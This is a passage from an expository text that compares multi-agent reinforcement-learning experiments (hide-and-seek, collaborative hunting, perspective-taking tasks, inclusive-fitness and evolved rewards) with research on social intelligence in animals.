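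The sociable and less sociable lines of quail were equally likely to look where another quail was looking. In a second test, there were two cups, and the one next to another quail held a mealworm. The researchers had expected the sociable line to learn this faster, but it needed an average of 69 trials, compared with 41 for the less sociable line.

The averages probably overstate that difference because they leave out five birds that failed to learn within 15 days, four from the less sociable line and one from the sociable line. Counting each of them at 120 trials, the most it could have had at eight a day, would change the averages to about 72 for the sociable line and 61 for the other. The experiment still gives no sign that selection for sociability improved social learning. It doesn't refute the social intelligence hypothesis, which concerns the difficulty of dealing with company, because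 the breeders selected birds for wanting company. Similarly, rewarding a software agent for staying near others wouldn't necessarily make it better at dealing with them.

### Two models of how intelligence evolves

Researchers who observe animals struggle to separate the effects of companions from those of food or temperament. In a computer model, they decide which problems the simulated animals face.

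McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, evolved small neural networks that played repeated games in pairs. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player received 6 if both cooperated and 2 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 7 and the cooperator 1. The other was the snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each would like the other to shovel but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck.

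After each round, a network received both players' payoffs and produced a probability of cooperating in the next. It could have up to ten neurons for computing and ten for memory. A network without any just repeated its first move. In each generation, all 50 networks played one another, and those with higher fitness were more likely to reproduce:

fitness = average payoff per round − penalty for the number of neurons

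Random mutations added or removed neurons and changed the connections. The penalty matters because real brains use a lot of energy. A human brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its oxygen.

A ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma shows when neurons benefit a player despite the penalty for having them. Two players that always defect earn 20 points each. A reciprocator cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move, so it earns only 19 against a defector, but two reciprocators earn 60 each. Once a few reciprocators meet one another, the extra points can outweigh the penalty for their neurons. But when nearly everyone reciprocates, a player that always cooperates also earns 60 and avoids the penalty. These players spread until defectors exploit them and cooperation collapses.

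The simulated populations went through cycles like this for 50,000 generations. McNally and colleagues found the strongest selection for extra neurons while cooperation was rising above the level expected from a single encounter. In the snowdrift game, selection for neurons also grew stronger as more of the population used responsive strategies, much as in Humphrey's ratchet. But greater intelligence didn't make the populations more cooperative overall, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma, those with more neurons cooperated somewhat less on average.

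The model shows that cooperation problems alone can select for larger networks, at least up to its limit of 20 neurons. It can't show whether such problems mattered more than finding food, because the networks never had to find any.

A model of human brain growth does make that comparison. González-Forero, Faulwasser and Lehmann (2017), in *A model for brain life history evolution*, presented an early version, and González-Forero and Gómez-Robles explain how it works. A simulated female divides her energy among her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain uses some of its share to learn and remember skills for obtaining energy. Her total energy budget is

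energy = *k* × *e* × (body mass)^*b*

where *k* and *b* are constants and *e*, between 0 and 1, measures how well she extracts energy from her surroundings. Larger brains allow more skill, and skill raises *e*, but growing and maintaining a brain also uses energy. She faces a fixed mixture of four kinds of challenge:

- ecological challenges, such as finding food alone
- cooperative challenges, such as finding food with a partner
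- competition with another individual
- competition between her pair and another pair

In a 2018 study, González-Forero and Gardner varied the mix of ecological and social pressures, calculated how brain and body would evolve under each mix, and compared the results with measurements from fossils and living people. The comparison favoured ecological causes over social ones.

*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (2024) complicates the explanation. In its version of the model, natural selection favours females with more mature egg follicles, which determine their fertility, and never directly favours a larger brain. Under the right ecological conditions, and possibly with culture, the inherited changes that give females more follicles later in life also enlarge their brains. The large human brain would then be a by-product, although the skills it supports help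 explain why brain size and follicle count are connected.

The model's assumptions may understate the importance of social life. Skills help only by bringing in energy, partners are always the same age, and females reproduce without males. A skill for winning mates would therefore be useless in this model, whereas Gavrilets and Vose's simulated males became more intelligent by competing for mates. The two models' results differ partly because intelligence has different uses in each.

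The brain-growth model and the evidence on diet are reasons to doubt that rivals alone would produce broad intelligence in a simple world. The hide-and-seek experiment supports the same doubt, since the agents developed fewer strategies when the researchers removed the walls.

### What training includes and leaves out

The table compares the conditions that shape social animals with those in the main training experiments.

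| Condition | Social animals | Training experiments |
|---|---|---|
| What is selected | Inherited traits that lead to more descendants | Usually only actions that raise a reward; capture the flag also selected whole agents |
| Inheritance | Genes, and in some species traditions | Approximated in capture the flag by copying networks |
| Death and reproduction | Every generation dies and leaves offspring | Present in Sims's evolved creatures, approximated in capture the flag, otherwise absent |
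| Kinship | Relatives share genes | Absent, though hide-and-seek teammates shared a network and a reward |
| Recognising individuals over years | Common in species with lasting relationships | Absent; an agent's memory usually covers one game |
| Choice of partners | Animals can often seek out or avoid one another | Mostly absent; the training program forms the teams and matches |
| Rank | Affects conflict and mating in many species | No lasting hierarchy |
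| Energy cost of a brain | High | Absent for the agents; designers fix the size of the network |
| Childhood | A period of growth, often with parental care | Loosely approximated by the sumo wrestlers' early rewards |
| Varied ecology | Food, weather and predators all change | Random arenas in hide-and-seek, many games in XLand, but often a single game |

The social intelligence hypothesis tries to explain why some animals evolved a greater capacity to learn. The most important difference is that training normally leaves this capacity unchanged, because designers choose the size of the network and the learning algorithm beforehand. Training is therefore more like growing up in demanding company than like evolving a larger brain. The closest animal evidence may come from the young magpies, in which the advantage of a large group appeared only as the birds grew older.

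Capture-the-flag training selected whole agents, but each copy of a strong agent received everything that agent had learned, whereas a young animal inherits genes and must learn most skills for itself. Copying speeds up progress and makes a childhood spent learning unnecessary, but it also leaves agents no reason to teach one another.

Abilities could rise further in software than in animals because agents don't have to supply the energy that a larger network uses. In Gavrilets and Vose's model, abilities stopped rising when large brains became too great a burden, and McNally and colleagues found that simple cooperators returned once the benefits of extra neurons no longer outweighed the burden. A trained agent loses no reward by having a large network. Developers pay for the computing, but they can enlarge the network whenever they think it worthwhile.

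Lasting relationships are harder to recreate in training. *The Social Relevance of Numbers* (Macchinizzi, Felisatti and Rugani, 2025) reports that baboons know the rank and family of other members of their group, and that ravens keep track of rank even in neighbouring groups. A hide-and-seek game lasts only 240 steps, and capture-the-flag agents kept changing teammates, so these agents had little use for remembering who helped them last time. The agents in Perolat's orchard trained with the same neighbours for thousands of episodes, so their policies could adapt to one another, but they carried nothing from one episode to the next except changes to their weights.

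Partner choice could also ease the free-rider problem in the orchard, because an animal that can leave a cheating partner can protect itself without bearing the burden of punishing it.

Rank may matter less for general ability. Speechley and colleagues report that Western Australian magpies have no consistent hierarchy, yet birds in large groups still learned faster. Rank may instead favour particular skills, such as working out that A outranks C after seeing A beat B and B beat C. Paper wasps, which have hierarchies, can make this inference, while honeybees, which don't, fail the test. Two wasp species did equally well even though one lives in more complex groups, so the skill doesn't seem to grow steadily with social complexity.

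Language models inherit a kind of culture from human writing, so a model starting self-play like SPIRAL's already has far more knowledge than any young animal. Such self-play still lacks most of the other conditions in the table, because copies of one model play short games and have no lasting relationships.

### Three kinds of social structure

Adding these conditions one at a time may not be enough. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues group them into three kinds of social structure. Each kind gives individuals different experiences, and so different things to learn.

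The first is collective living, in which individuals affect those nearby without needing to know who they are. Bacteria do this when they respond to chemical signals from their neighbours. Most experiments with trained agents are in this category, including hide-and-seek and Malthusian reinforcement learning. Crowding and arms races push these agents to try something new, but usually only for a time.

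In the second structure, individuals know one another and form relationships, so they can return favours, form alliances and cheat selectively. This structure also depends on biology that trained agents don't have. In mammals, birth and nursing release oxytocin, a hormone that strengthens the bond between mother and young. Friendships and alliances build on the same system. Male chimpanzees, for example, maintain alliances through grooming, and these alliances affect who mates.

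Social bonds make relationships easier to manage, so an animal doesn't have to work out how to cooperate from scratch. This complicates the social intelligence hypothesis, because some species may solve social problems through attachment instead of greater intelligence. An agent with random weights starts with neither attachment nor intelligence, which may be one reason self-interested agents so often fail at social dilemmas.

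Relationships also let animals learn from one another. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues report that trained agents readily learn to follow a more knowledgeable agent through a maze. But an agent can copy only what another already does. If discovering a behavior takes much more effort than copying it, copiers may do better than innovators until there is little new to copy.

The third structure arises when a group becomes a single unit, as when single cells evolved into animals or solitary insects evolved into colonies. Biologists call this a major evolutionary transition. The group gains ways to control its members' incentives, suppress conflict and divide the work. It can also give all its members a reason to switch to cooperation together, which solves dilemmas that no member could escape alone.

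Closer cooperation doesn't always increase the pressure for intelligence, and may reduce it. Worker insects have evolved specialised roles and smaller brains. Among social mammals, brain size, aggression and alliance-building all decline as group members become more closely related. Ashton and colleagues cite similar evidence that brains are especially large in species whose groups contain few relatives, where interests conflict more often.

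The closest machine counterpart is hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a high-level controller decides which of several low-level policies should act. Training is difficult because both levels have to learn at once. The controller can't learn which policy to choose until the policies are competent, but they can't learn to be useful until it chooses sensibly among them.

Human societies combine all three structures without turning people into interchangeable workers. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues attribute this to language, which lets people store knowledge outside any one brain, agree on rules and move between groups. This leads to what they call compounding innovation, in which each discovery makes further discoveries possible. They judge that "contemporary multi-agent algorithms still fail at compounding innovation" and that each mechanism has had only partial success by itself.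 They propose combining the mechanisms, with designers supplying some parts, such as curiosity, and leaving others to emerge.

This claim predates much of the recent work with language models, but later results in Core War don't contradict it, since new programs changed less and less as the rounds went on. The proposed remedy is more speculative, because humans are the only clear example of rapid compounding innovation and it is hard to tell which of these conditions were necessary.

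### Rewards based on shared genes

Kinship is the missing condition researchers have tried to add most directly. In biology, inclusive fitness is the idea that an animal can spread its genes by helping relatives as well as by having offspring. *Toward Evolutionary Autocurricula* (2022) proposed a reward based on this idea, and *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) gives a fuller account.

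Each agent has a genotype, which is a short list of numbers that stand for genes. The similarity *h* between two agents is the fraction of positions at which their lists match. For example, the genotypes 1111 and 1110 match in three places out of four, so *h* is 0.75. When two agents interact, each receives

inclusive reward = own payoff + *h* × the other's payoff

Suppose cooperating costs an agent *c* and gives its partner *b*. Without the second term, cooperation always lowers the agent's reward. With it, cooperating changes the reward by *hb* − *c*, so an agent gains whenever

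*hb* > *c*

This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, the condition under which natural selection favours helping a relative. If *b* is 2 and *c* is 1, agents with a similarity of 0.75 gain 0.5 by cooperating (0.75 × 2 − 1), and the dilemma disappears.

The first experiment used 64 agents, one for each possible combination of six genes with two variants each. At every step, each agent played a Prisoner's Dilemma against every agent, including itself. It knew which opponent it was facing but not that opponent's genes, so it had to learn how to treat each one separately. The agents learned to cooperate with those whose genetic similarity to them was above *c*/*b*, as Hamilton's rule predicts. With ordinary rewards, they all defected.

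In the second experiment, agents couldn't tell their opponents apart, so they had to treat them all the same way. The researchers arranged 64 agents in eight communities, each with its own genotype, and linked each agent to an average of nine others. More agents cooperated when most of their links were within their own community and when the benefit of cooperating was large compared with the sacrifice. This reproduces another idea from biology, that animals that stay close to where they were born can favour relatives without recognising them. Fewer agents cooperated when given ordinary rewards, though some still did.

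These results show that agents can learn from such a reward, but they are little evidence of whether kin-based cooperation would arise by itself. The formula already contains Hamilton's condition, and the agents were trained to maximize only their immediate reward, so any that learned successfully would follow the rule. The agents also never died or reproduced, and their genes affected only whose payoffs counted toward their reward. Other simulations have let the rewards themselves evolve.

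The measure of similarity also differs from biological relatedness. Biologists usually measure relatedness against the population average, which would put two random individuals at zero. Here, with two variants of each gene, two random genotypes match in half their positions on average, so unrelated agents would often cooperate whenever the benefit was more than twice the cost.

The researchers' larger aim is a world in which relatedness among agents keeps changing. They propose using Neural MMO, a simulated landscape where agents gather food and water and can fight. An agent could also reproduce by giving a quarter of its health and resources to its offspring, whose genes might mutate. In one suggested scheme, an agent would receive a reward at every step for each genotype still alive, weighted by that genotype's similarity to its own.

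Such a reward could produce alliances that don't follow fixed teams. Suppose type A shares 60% of its genes with B and with C, but B and C share only 20% with each other. If food became scarce, B and C might fight, while A would have reason to help both. If A kept them from fighting, it would earn 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 per step. If B and C destroyed each other, it would earn 1. If A couldn't stop the fighting, it might do best to side with one of them and help it survive, for a reward of 1.6.

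The researchers expect these conditions to produce an arms race of increasingly sophisticated strategies. Both the 2022 and 2025 papers present the open-ended world as future work, so the prediction remains untested. The 2025 paper also cites a 2020 experiment in which agents learned to survive and reproduce in a population of changing size. Its rewards were similar, but the researchers don't regard its results as clear evidence of social behaviour beyond fixed teams.

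## Whether the agents think like animals

The training experiments leave out many of the conditions that shape social animals, but the agents could still have developed similar abilities in another way. In hide-and-seek, for example, the hiders built shelters while the seekers still couldn't move, which looks like planning for the search. But training only made the hiders' actions more likely when they led to situations with a high expected reward. A trained hider can therefore build a shelter by responding to what it observes at each step, without imagining a seeker.

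Researchers face the same difficulty with animals. *Standoff* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2024) describes a low-ranking chimpanzee that sees a fig fall and roll to a spot that a dominant chimpanzee can't see. The low-ranking one takes the fig. It may have worked out that its rival doesn't know where the fig is, or it may have learned that taking food is safe whenever it can't see its rival's eyes.

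### What a fair test needs

The two explanations predict different behaviour if the dominant chimpanzee watches the fig come to rest and then turns its back. A chimpanzee that only checks whether it can see its rival's eyes will go for the fig, while one that keeps track of what its rival knows will expect the rival to come for the fig. A fair test includes cases like this, in which a simple cue gives the wrong answer. Michelson points out in *Theory of Mind* that researchers have to infer such skills from behaviour, so their tests must rule out other explanations.

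The situation also has to be new, because an agent that has played hundreds of millions of games may have learned a separate response to every common situation, just as the robot in the corridor might have learned only to turn right. In *The goggles experiment*, Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015) let chimpanzees find out for themselves whether an object was opaque or see-through, then tested whether the chimpanzees used this experience to infer what a competitor could see. Memories of how rivals behaved are of little help when the object is unfamiliar.

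Finally, a score means little without a baseline, which is the score of an agent that lacks the training in question. If an agent with random weights learns the test task just as quickly, the earlier training did not speed up learning.

### Five tests for the hide-and-seek agents

Baker and colleagues gave their agents five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and actions as hide-and-seek. The baselines were agents that started from random weights and agents that had trained with rewards for curiosity.

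| Test | Task | Result after hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind a wall to the left or right, then report how many went each way | Slightly worse than after curiosity training |
| Lock and return | Find and lock a box in an arena with six rooms, then go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Sequential lock | Discover the order in which four boxes will lock, using ramps to get between rooms without doors | Slightly better than both baselines |
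| Construction from blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder from eight boxes | Same final reward as starting from random weights, but slightly slower to learn |

In four of the tests, the agents kept learning from rewards, so the results measure how much their earlier training helped them learn the new task. In the counting test, the researchers froze the agent's network and trained only a small added part to read the answer from its memory, so the result measures what information the network already stored.

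The most surprising result is that the hiders, which had built shelters in hundreds of millions of games, had no advantage when they had to build one around a cylinder. Their skill helped them hide but didn't generalize to building shelters for other purposes.

Baker and colleagues think the agents' skills were "entangled": the network had mixed them with other things it had learned, so further training couldn't easily separate and reuse them. They distinguish these skills from features, which are useful facts a network extracts from its observations, such as where a box is. They suggest that the agents reused features in the three tests where they did better, and that the other two tests would have required reusing whole skills.

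For example, a hider might start building only when it sees seekers or the countdown to the end of the preparation phase. The test procedure may also have contributed. Before each test, the researchers randomly reset the weights of the network's last layer, which turns its internal activity into actions. This could make a skill hard to reuse even if the rest of the network had stored it well. The differences were also small, and most of the comparisons rest on three training runs.

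### How the scores changed during training

The researchers also saved a copy of the agents from each of the six stages of strategy and gave every copy the same tests. If the arms race had made the agents more capable in general, later copies should have done better on every test.

Only the tests of memory and navigation showed this pattern. On lock and return, scores rose with every stage, and agents from the sixth stage did 20% better than those from the first.

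On object counting, agents from the first stage did far better than both baselines, but later agents lost the ability. This may be because early seekers had to keep track of hiders that ran out of sight, while later hiders spent most of the game behind locked boxes. The skill would then have stopped affecting the reward, so nothing in training would have preserved it. Tests of only the final agents would not have shown that competition had ever produced this ability.

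Scores on the two building tests had little to do with which stage an agent had reached. Agents from the first stage, which hadn't yet learned to use a box or a ramp, did about as well as the experienced fort builders. The six stages therefore describe increasingly elaborate ways to win one game, and only memory clearly improved along with them.

### Hunting in a team

Teamwork raises the same question about what goes on inside the agents. When lions or chimpanzees hunt in a group, some may chase the prey while others block its escape. Biologists call hunting with such complementary roles collaborative hunting. Birds, reptiles and fish also do it, though many have thought that it requires a large brain and perhaps theory of mind, the ability to work out what others want, know or believe.

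In *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) tested whether simple trial and error could be enough to produce collaborative hunting. One, two or three simulated predators had 30 seconds to catch one prey in an open square. Each agent had its own network, which received every agent's position and velocity and was trained over the course of a million games. No part of the network was designed to predict what a partner would do, and each agent treated the others as part of its surroundings.

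The researchers varied the predators' acceleration and whether a catch rewarded all of them or only the one that made it. When predators were at least as fast as the prey, a lone predator succeeded about 99% of the time, so teamwork could add little. When they were 20% slower, a lone predator rarely succeeded and groups did much better.

Some of that improvement would come from numbers alone. If each predator has an independent chance *p* of catching the prey, the chance that at least one of *n* predators succeeds is

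1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.1, for example, three predators would succeed 27% of the time. The slow groups improved by much more than such a calculation predicted, except for pairs that didn't share the reward.

Pairs that shared the reward divided the work. One predator chased the prey, while the other took a different route and blocked its path. The researchers measured this by comparing maps of where each agent spent its time. With a shared reward, the chaser's map had a correlation of 0.65 with the prey's, and the blocker's only 0.01. Without sharing, both predators followed the prey closely, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.78. Groups of three were about equally successful with or without sharing, perhaps because three predators could trap the prey against the edge of the square even when they didn't share the reward.

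The researchers then looked for the rule behind this behaviour. In predators that shared the reward, the network's internal activity mostly reflected how far each predator was from the prey. The network computed the other predator's distance from the prey, which wasn't included in its input. A short hand-coded program could also produce similar hunting. It selected from a few ways of moving based on which predator was closer to the prey and whether a distance was above or below a fixed threshold.

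The predators also did well when ten men controlled the prey with a joystick, which led to positions the predators had rarely experienced. A lone predator sometimes behaved oddly, for instance by staying in one place, but groups seldom did and usually caught the prey.

A few rules about distance can produce the same divided roles, so these roles are not evidence that trained agents understand their partners. The same caution applies to the hide-and-seek agents that trapped the seekers, although one hider regularly stood back until its teammates had finished, which looked considerate.

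The study also weakens the common argument that collaborative hunting alone shows an animal has theory of mind. eLife's *What does it take to hunt together?*, a summary for general readers, adds that such hunting may be more widespread than biologists thought, including between different species. But the study doesn't show that chimpanzees follow simple distance rules, because different mental processes can lead to the same behaviour. The agents also practised for a million games, far more hunts than any chimpanzee could take part in. Tsutsui and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation left out energy use, hidden information, communication and features of the landscape.

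### What a rival can see

Competition for food tests more directly whether an animal takes another's viewpoint into account. In the original experiments, two chimpanzees in facing cages competed for food placed between them. A dominant chimpanzee nearly always takes any food that both can reach, but the subordinate got more when the dominant couldn't see one of the pieces.

Labash, Aru and colleagues (2019) built a simple software version in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Only the subordinate could move and learn. The dominant could see everything in front of it but nothing behind it. The subordinate earned 1,000 points for eating food the dominant couldn't see and lost 1,000 for eating food the dominant could see. After 20 million steps of training, the best agent ate the food in 93.4% of the cases where it should and avoided it in 99.3% of the cases where it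 shouldn't.

The researchers presented the scene either as a fixed map or from the subordinate's viewpoint. A network trained only to predict whether the dominant could see the food learned faster from the map. But among the agents that had to walk to the food, only those that both saw and moved relative to their own position learned the task well. In three of the four kinds of agent, the researchers could tell from the network's internal activity whether the dominant could see the food. An agent may therefore contain the right information without being able to act on it, so poor behaviour doesn't always show that an ability is missing.

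The test had no new situations. Training lasted twenty million steps, or at least 200,000 games. The best kind of agent had only 26,400 possible starting arrangements, so it had probably practised most of them several times. Labash and colleagues point out that chimpanzees and children solve such tasks without being trained on them. They call their agents' ability "level 0" perspective-taking, by which they mean correct behaviour after extensive practice. The task also had none of the barriers that hid the food from the dominant chimpanzee.

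This task did not require the agent to treat the dominant as an animal with a mind. If the researchers had replaced the dominant with a lamp that lit half the room, and had punished the agent for eating food in the light, the agent could have learned to avoid that food in the same way.

Michelson and colleagues designed a task, Standoff, that is much harder to solve with such a rule. A player watches as two treats, one large and one small, are hidden in two of five boxes and sometimes swapped. An opponent chooses first and goes for the larger treat if it thinks it knows where that is. A wall sometimes blocks the opponent's view, so it may never learn that a treat exists, or may believe that a treat is still in its old box. The player should take the best treat that the opponent won't choose. The researchers generated 47,040 different trials.

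Researchers trained a small network by giving it the correct box for each training trial, so this was not self-play and the opponent didn't learn. The network scored at least 97% on the kinds of trial it had practised, compared with 20% for guessing. It did much worse on other kinds unless the choices it had learned also happened to work there.

The most informative version imitated the way researchers introduce animals to the task. The network was trained on some trials without an opponent and some with an opponent that always knew where both treats were. The rule "take the large treat when alone and the small one when an opponent is present" was enough to succeed in those trials. The network then did poorly when the opponent had missed something, which is when that rule fails. Michelson and colleagues conclude that the network had learned shallow patterns.

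The networks' mistakes also differed from those of chimpanzees. Chimpanzees in a similar test could distinguish a rival that knew where a treat was from one that didn't, but became confused when the rival knew about one treat and not the other. If the networks had the same limitation, practice on these mixed cases should have helped with the simpler cases more than practice on the simpler cases helped with the mixed ones. On average, the opposite happened, although the results varied widely.

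In a follow-up, *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task*, Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda looked for the part of the task that was hardest to learn. They divided the task into small steps, such as locating the treats, judging when the opponent's view was blocked and working out what each side believed. A program with hand-written rules for every step solved all the trials. They then replaced one rule at a time with a small neural network that had to learn that step from limited experience.

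Networks that learned to locate the treats for the player also did well on new trials. Networks that had to learn when the opponent could see did worst. After practice on easier cases, they chose correctly in only 40–52% of the hardest trials. One reason may be that practice with a fully informed opponent doesn't teach the difference between seeing and not seeing, since a network that always assumed the opponent could see would make no mistakes.

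The researchers also tried using the same network weights for the player's own view and its predictions about the opponent. This follows a theory that people understand others by imagining themselves in their place. Sharing the weights didn't consistently help with new situations.

Michelson and colleagues also cite a 2025 model by Quillien and Taylor-Davies, in which agents with limited resources do better by tracking what others know than by tracking what they believe. The model reproduced patterns in the test results of primates and young children. Some strengths and weaknesses of animal minds may therefore come from having to conserve limited resources, which agents in self-play experiments have little need to do.

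### The Animal-AI tests

The Animal-AI tests cover a wider range of abilities. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) introduced them along with a competition. A single agent searches a simulated arena for food, and each task tests an ability that psychologists study in animals. In one kind of task, the lights go out and the agent has to find its way from memory. The organisers kept the tasks secret at first, to see how well agents could do without training on them. They also sorted the tasks into categories, so each agent received a profile of its strengths and weaknesses as well as a total score.

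*The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) reports that children aged six to ten did significantly better than the best entrants. According to *Articulated Animal AI* (2024), the best agents fell well behind children in every category except simple food retrieval, navigating from memory, and judging quantities. The gap may have been smaller for quantities partly because the children also found those tasks hard, along with tasks about cause and effect and remembering hidden objects.

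Later researchers gave some of the tasks to language models. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024), children scored higher than the models at every level of difficulty, and the models never did better than the top ten competition agents. The competition agents had the advantage of training in the same environment. On several levels, both the models and the agents almost always failed, so those levels couldn't distinguish between them.

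These were 2024 models, so their scores don't show what current ones can do. The performance of the shelter-building model in *AgentGarten* suggests that newer models may handle simulated objects better, but that experiment did not include children's results for comparison.

The Animal-AI results provide a standard for comparison but little evidence about autocurricula, because each test involves only one agent. Researchers could use the same tests to find out whether training against other agents improves abilities such as remembering hidden objects.

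### Do the abilities form an animal-like pattern?

We can put together only a rough profile of agents trained with others, because each study tested different agents on different tasks. They can remember where they started and divide a job among themselves, and some can track objects that have gone out of sight. They most clearly lack the ability to use a skill for a new purpose. The perspective-taking experiments suggest that agents also have trouble judging what a rival knows in unfamiliar situations. But the agents in those experiments didn't train against a rival that was also learning, so we don't know whether competition would help.

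In Ashton and colleagues' study of Australian magpies, birds that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. The hide-and-seek agents' abilities were less connected. During training, their memory improved, their counting got worse and their building hardly changed. The comparison is imperfect because the magpie study compared individual birds, while the hide-and-seek study compared stages of training. Not all animals show the magpies' pattern. Japanese macaques with strong social ties, for example, did better on only one of eight tests.

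The agents' profile doesn't closely match that of any animal in these studies. The clearest similarity is in how they learn. Tsutsui and colleagues note that reinforcement learning was inspired by associative learning, in which an animal connects events and actions with their consequences. They add that this is probably the most widespread way of learning among animals. Solitary animals learn this way too, so the similarity doesn't particularly support the idea that social training produces a social animal's mind.

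## Whether the agents acquire animal-like motives

Social animals are motivated to seek food and company, avoid predators and, in many species, compete for rank. Trained agents can learn from rewards without acquiring anything like a drive or a goal, even though they often behave as if they had such motives. For example, a hider in a game of hide-and-seek may act as if it wants to be safe.

### Reward, drive and goal

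The hiders' reward, like the corridor robot's, was only a number the algorithm used to adjust the weights. The hiders didn't observe it, and after training they can build forts without it.

A drive, such as hunger, is a source of reward inside an animal. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that food lies outside the animal, but the reward signal comes from within and depends partly on how hungry the animal is. Hunger evolved because it aided reproduction, but a hungry animal pursues food, not descendants. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls a reward function aligned with evolution if maximising the reward also maximises the agent's fitness. A drive can lose this alignment when conditions change, as with the taste for sugar, which helped people when sweet food was rare but can harm them when it is plentiful.

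A goal is an outcome that an agent pursues by whatever means the situation allows. A rat that wants the food at the end of a maze will look for another route if someone blocks the usual one. An agent's goal might match its reward or be something that accompanied the reward during training, or the agent might have no goal.

A hider that builds forts might aim to stay out of sight or to have a locked box in every doorway, or it might just have learned a long routine of responses to what it observes. All of these would have earned about the same reward in training, so we can't tell from the reward alone which one the hider learned. To find out, researchers could keep the seekers frozen and facing a wall for the whole game. A hider that aimed only to stay out of sight could stand behind them and ignore the boxes, while one that had learned a routine would probably build its fort anyway.

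In Baker and colleagues' test with the cylinder, the hiders' earlier training gave them no head start in building a shelter around it, so they probably hadn't learned a general aim of building shelters. They might still have wanted safety for themselves, which protecting a cylinder wouldn't provide. But nothing in the arena could injure a hider, and being seen mattered only because the training algorithm penalised it, so we can explain the forts without assuming that the hiders wanted anything.

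### Letting rewards evolve

Since animals get their drives from evolution, researchers have tried letting agents' rewards evolve too. Capture-the-flag training did this in a limited way, by copying and varying the reward values of successful agents.

Singh and colleagues describe the general problem as a search for the best reward function. An agent with reward function *r* lives in an environment chosen at random from a set of possible ones. By the end of its life it has a history *h* of everything it observed and did. A fitness function *F* scores this history, for example by counting the meals it contains. The best reward function is

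*r*\* = the *r* that gives the highest average *F*(*h*)

where the average covers all the environments the agent might face.

Suppose the food lies behind several closed doors. An agent rewarded only for eating may take most of its life to find its first meal, and eat 20 meals in total. An agent that also earns a small reward for opening doors might eat 60. The search would then favour also rewarding the agent for opening doors, even though opening a door provides no food by itself.

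This may be how animals came to enjoy activities that don't meet an immediate need. Singh and colleagues describe monkeys that worked for hours on mechanical puzzles with no reward but the puzzles themselves, and hungry rats that sometimes explored unfamiliar places before eating. Psychologists call the motivation for such behavior intrinsic. In two simulations, they found that the best reward functions could produce intrinsic motivation as well as the ordinary motivation to obtain things like food. Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no sharp boundary between the two, because activities differ only in how directly they contribute to reproductive success.

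Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, replaced the explicit fitness score with simulated birth and death. Each agent gained energy by eating and lost it by living and moving. Agents with more energy were more likely to have a child, and those that were old or short of energy were more likely to die. A child inherited its parent's rewards for eating and moving, with small random changes, and learned from those rewards by reinforcement learning. The term "selection pressure" applies almost literally to these agents, as it does to Sims's evolved creatures.

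A positive reward for food evolved from random starting values. The reward for movement became slightly negative in some agents, which resembles fatigue, and strongly positive in others, which was surprising because it could make them waste energy. An evolved drive therefore needn't be efficient, as long as the agents that have it still reproduce. When there was too much food, the rewards stopped evolving.

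### Fear of predators

In a second study, *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), Kanagawa and Doya added predators. An animal can't learn from its own death, so a fear of predators is more useful if it is present from birth. To see whether one would evolve, they gave each agent this reward on every step:

reward = *w*₁ × (items eaten) + 0.01 × *w*₂ × (effort) + 0.1 × *w*₃ × (closeness of the nearest prey) + 0.1 × *w*₄ × (closeness of the nearest predator)

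Closeness goes from 0, when no such animal is within range, to 1, when the agent is touching one. The four weights started near 0 and evolved. Newborn agents inherited the weights but not their parents' behaviour, so each started with a new random network and had to learn how to move and feed.

A negative *w*₄ acts like fear, because prey trained with it learn to keep away from predators. Suppose a prey animal has a *w*₁ of 10 and a *w*₄ of −20. It gains 10 for eating one item of food and loses 1 for each step with a predator at closeness 0.5. Ten such steps cancel the reward for a meal, so it will learn to leave food that is too close to a predator.

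Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation five times, for about 500 generations of prey each time. In three runs, most prey evolved a negative reward for seeing predators. In the other two, most evolved a positive one, together with a strong positive reward for seeing other prey. These prey may have relied on staying in groups instead of fleeing.

In one run, two family lines with different strategies coexisted for millions of steps. One formed larger groups, while the other lived more alone and turned away from predators more sharply. The solitary line eventually outnumbered the other. When predators had larger mouths, which made hunting easier, the prey developed stronger fear and a stronger attraction to each other. When food was scarce, more of the prey evolved an aversion to each other.

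The researchers also replaced the predators with fixed pits that took 10 units of energy from any agent that touched them. In all five runs in which the population survived, agents evolved a positive reward for seeing pits rather than a fear of them, probably because uneaten food collected around the pits. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that active hunting was important for the evolution of fear. But the pits were also less deadly than predators, since some agents survived three or four collisions, and the number of pits never grew, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

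The designers did not decide whether prey should avoid or approach predators, so the result is better evidence of an evolved motive than the behaviour of the hide-and-seek agents. Like animals, the prey also kept learning from their inherited rewards throughout their lives. But the designers chose the four quantities that could become rewarding, and evolution could only set how rewarding or punishing each one was. A negative weight also does not show that an agent feels afraid.

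Evolved rewards might also keep changing as conditions do. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2025) describes simulated creatures whose reward functions changed without outside intervention. The population gave up a behaviour that its rewards had initially encouraged but that proved harmful.

### Evolved altruism

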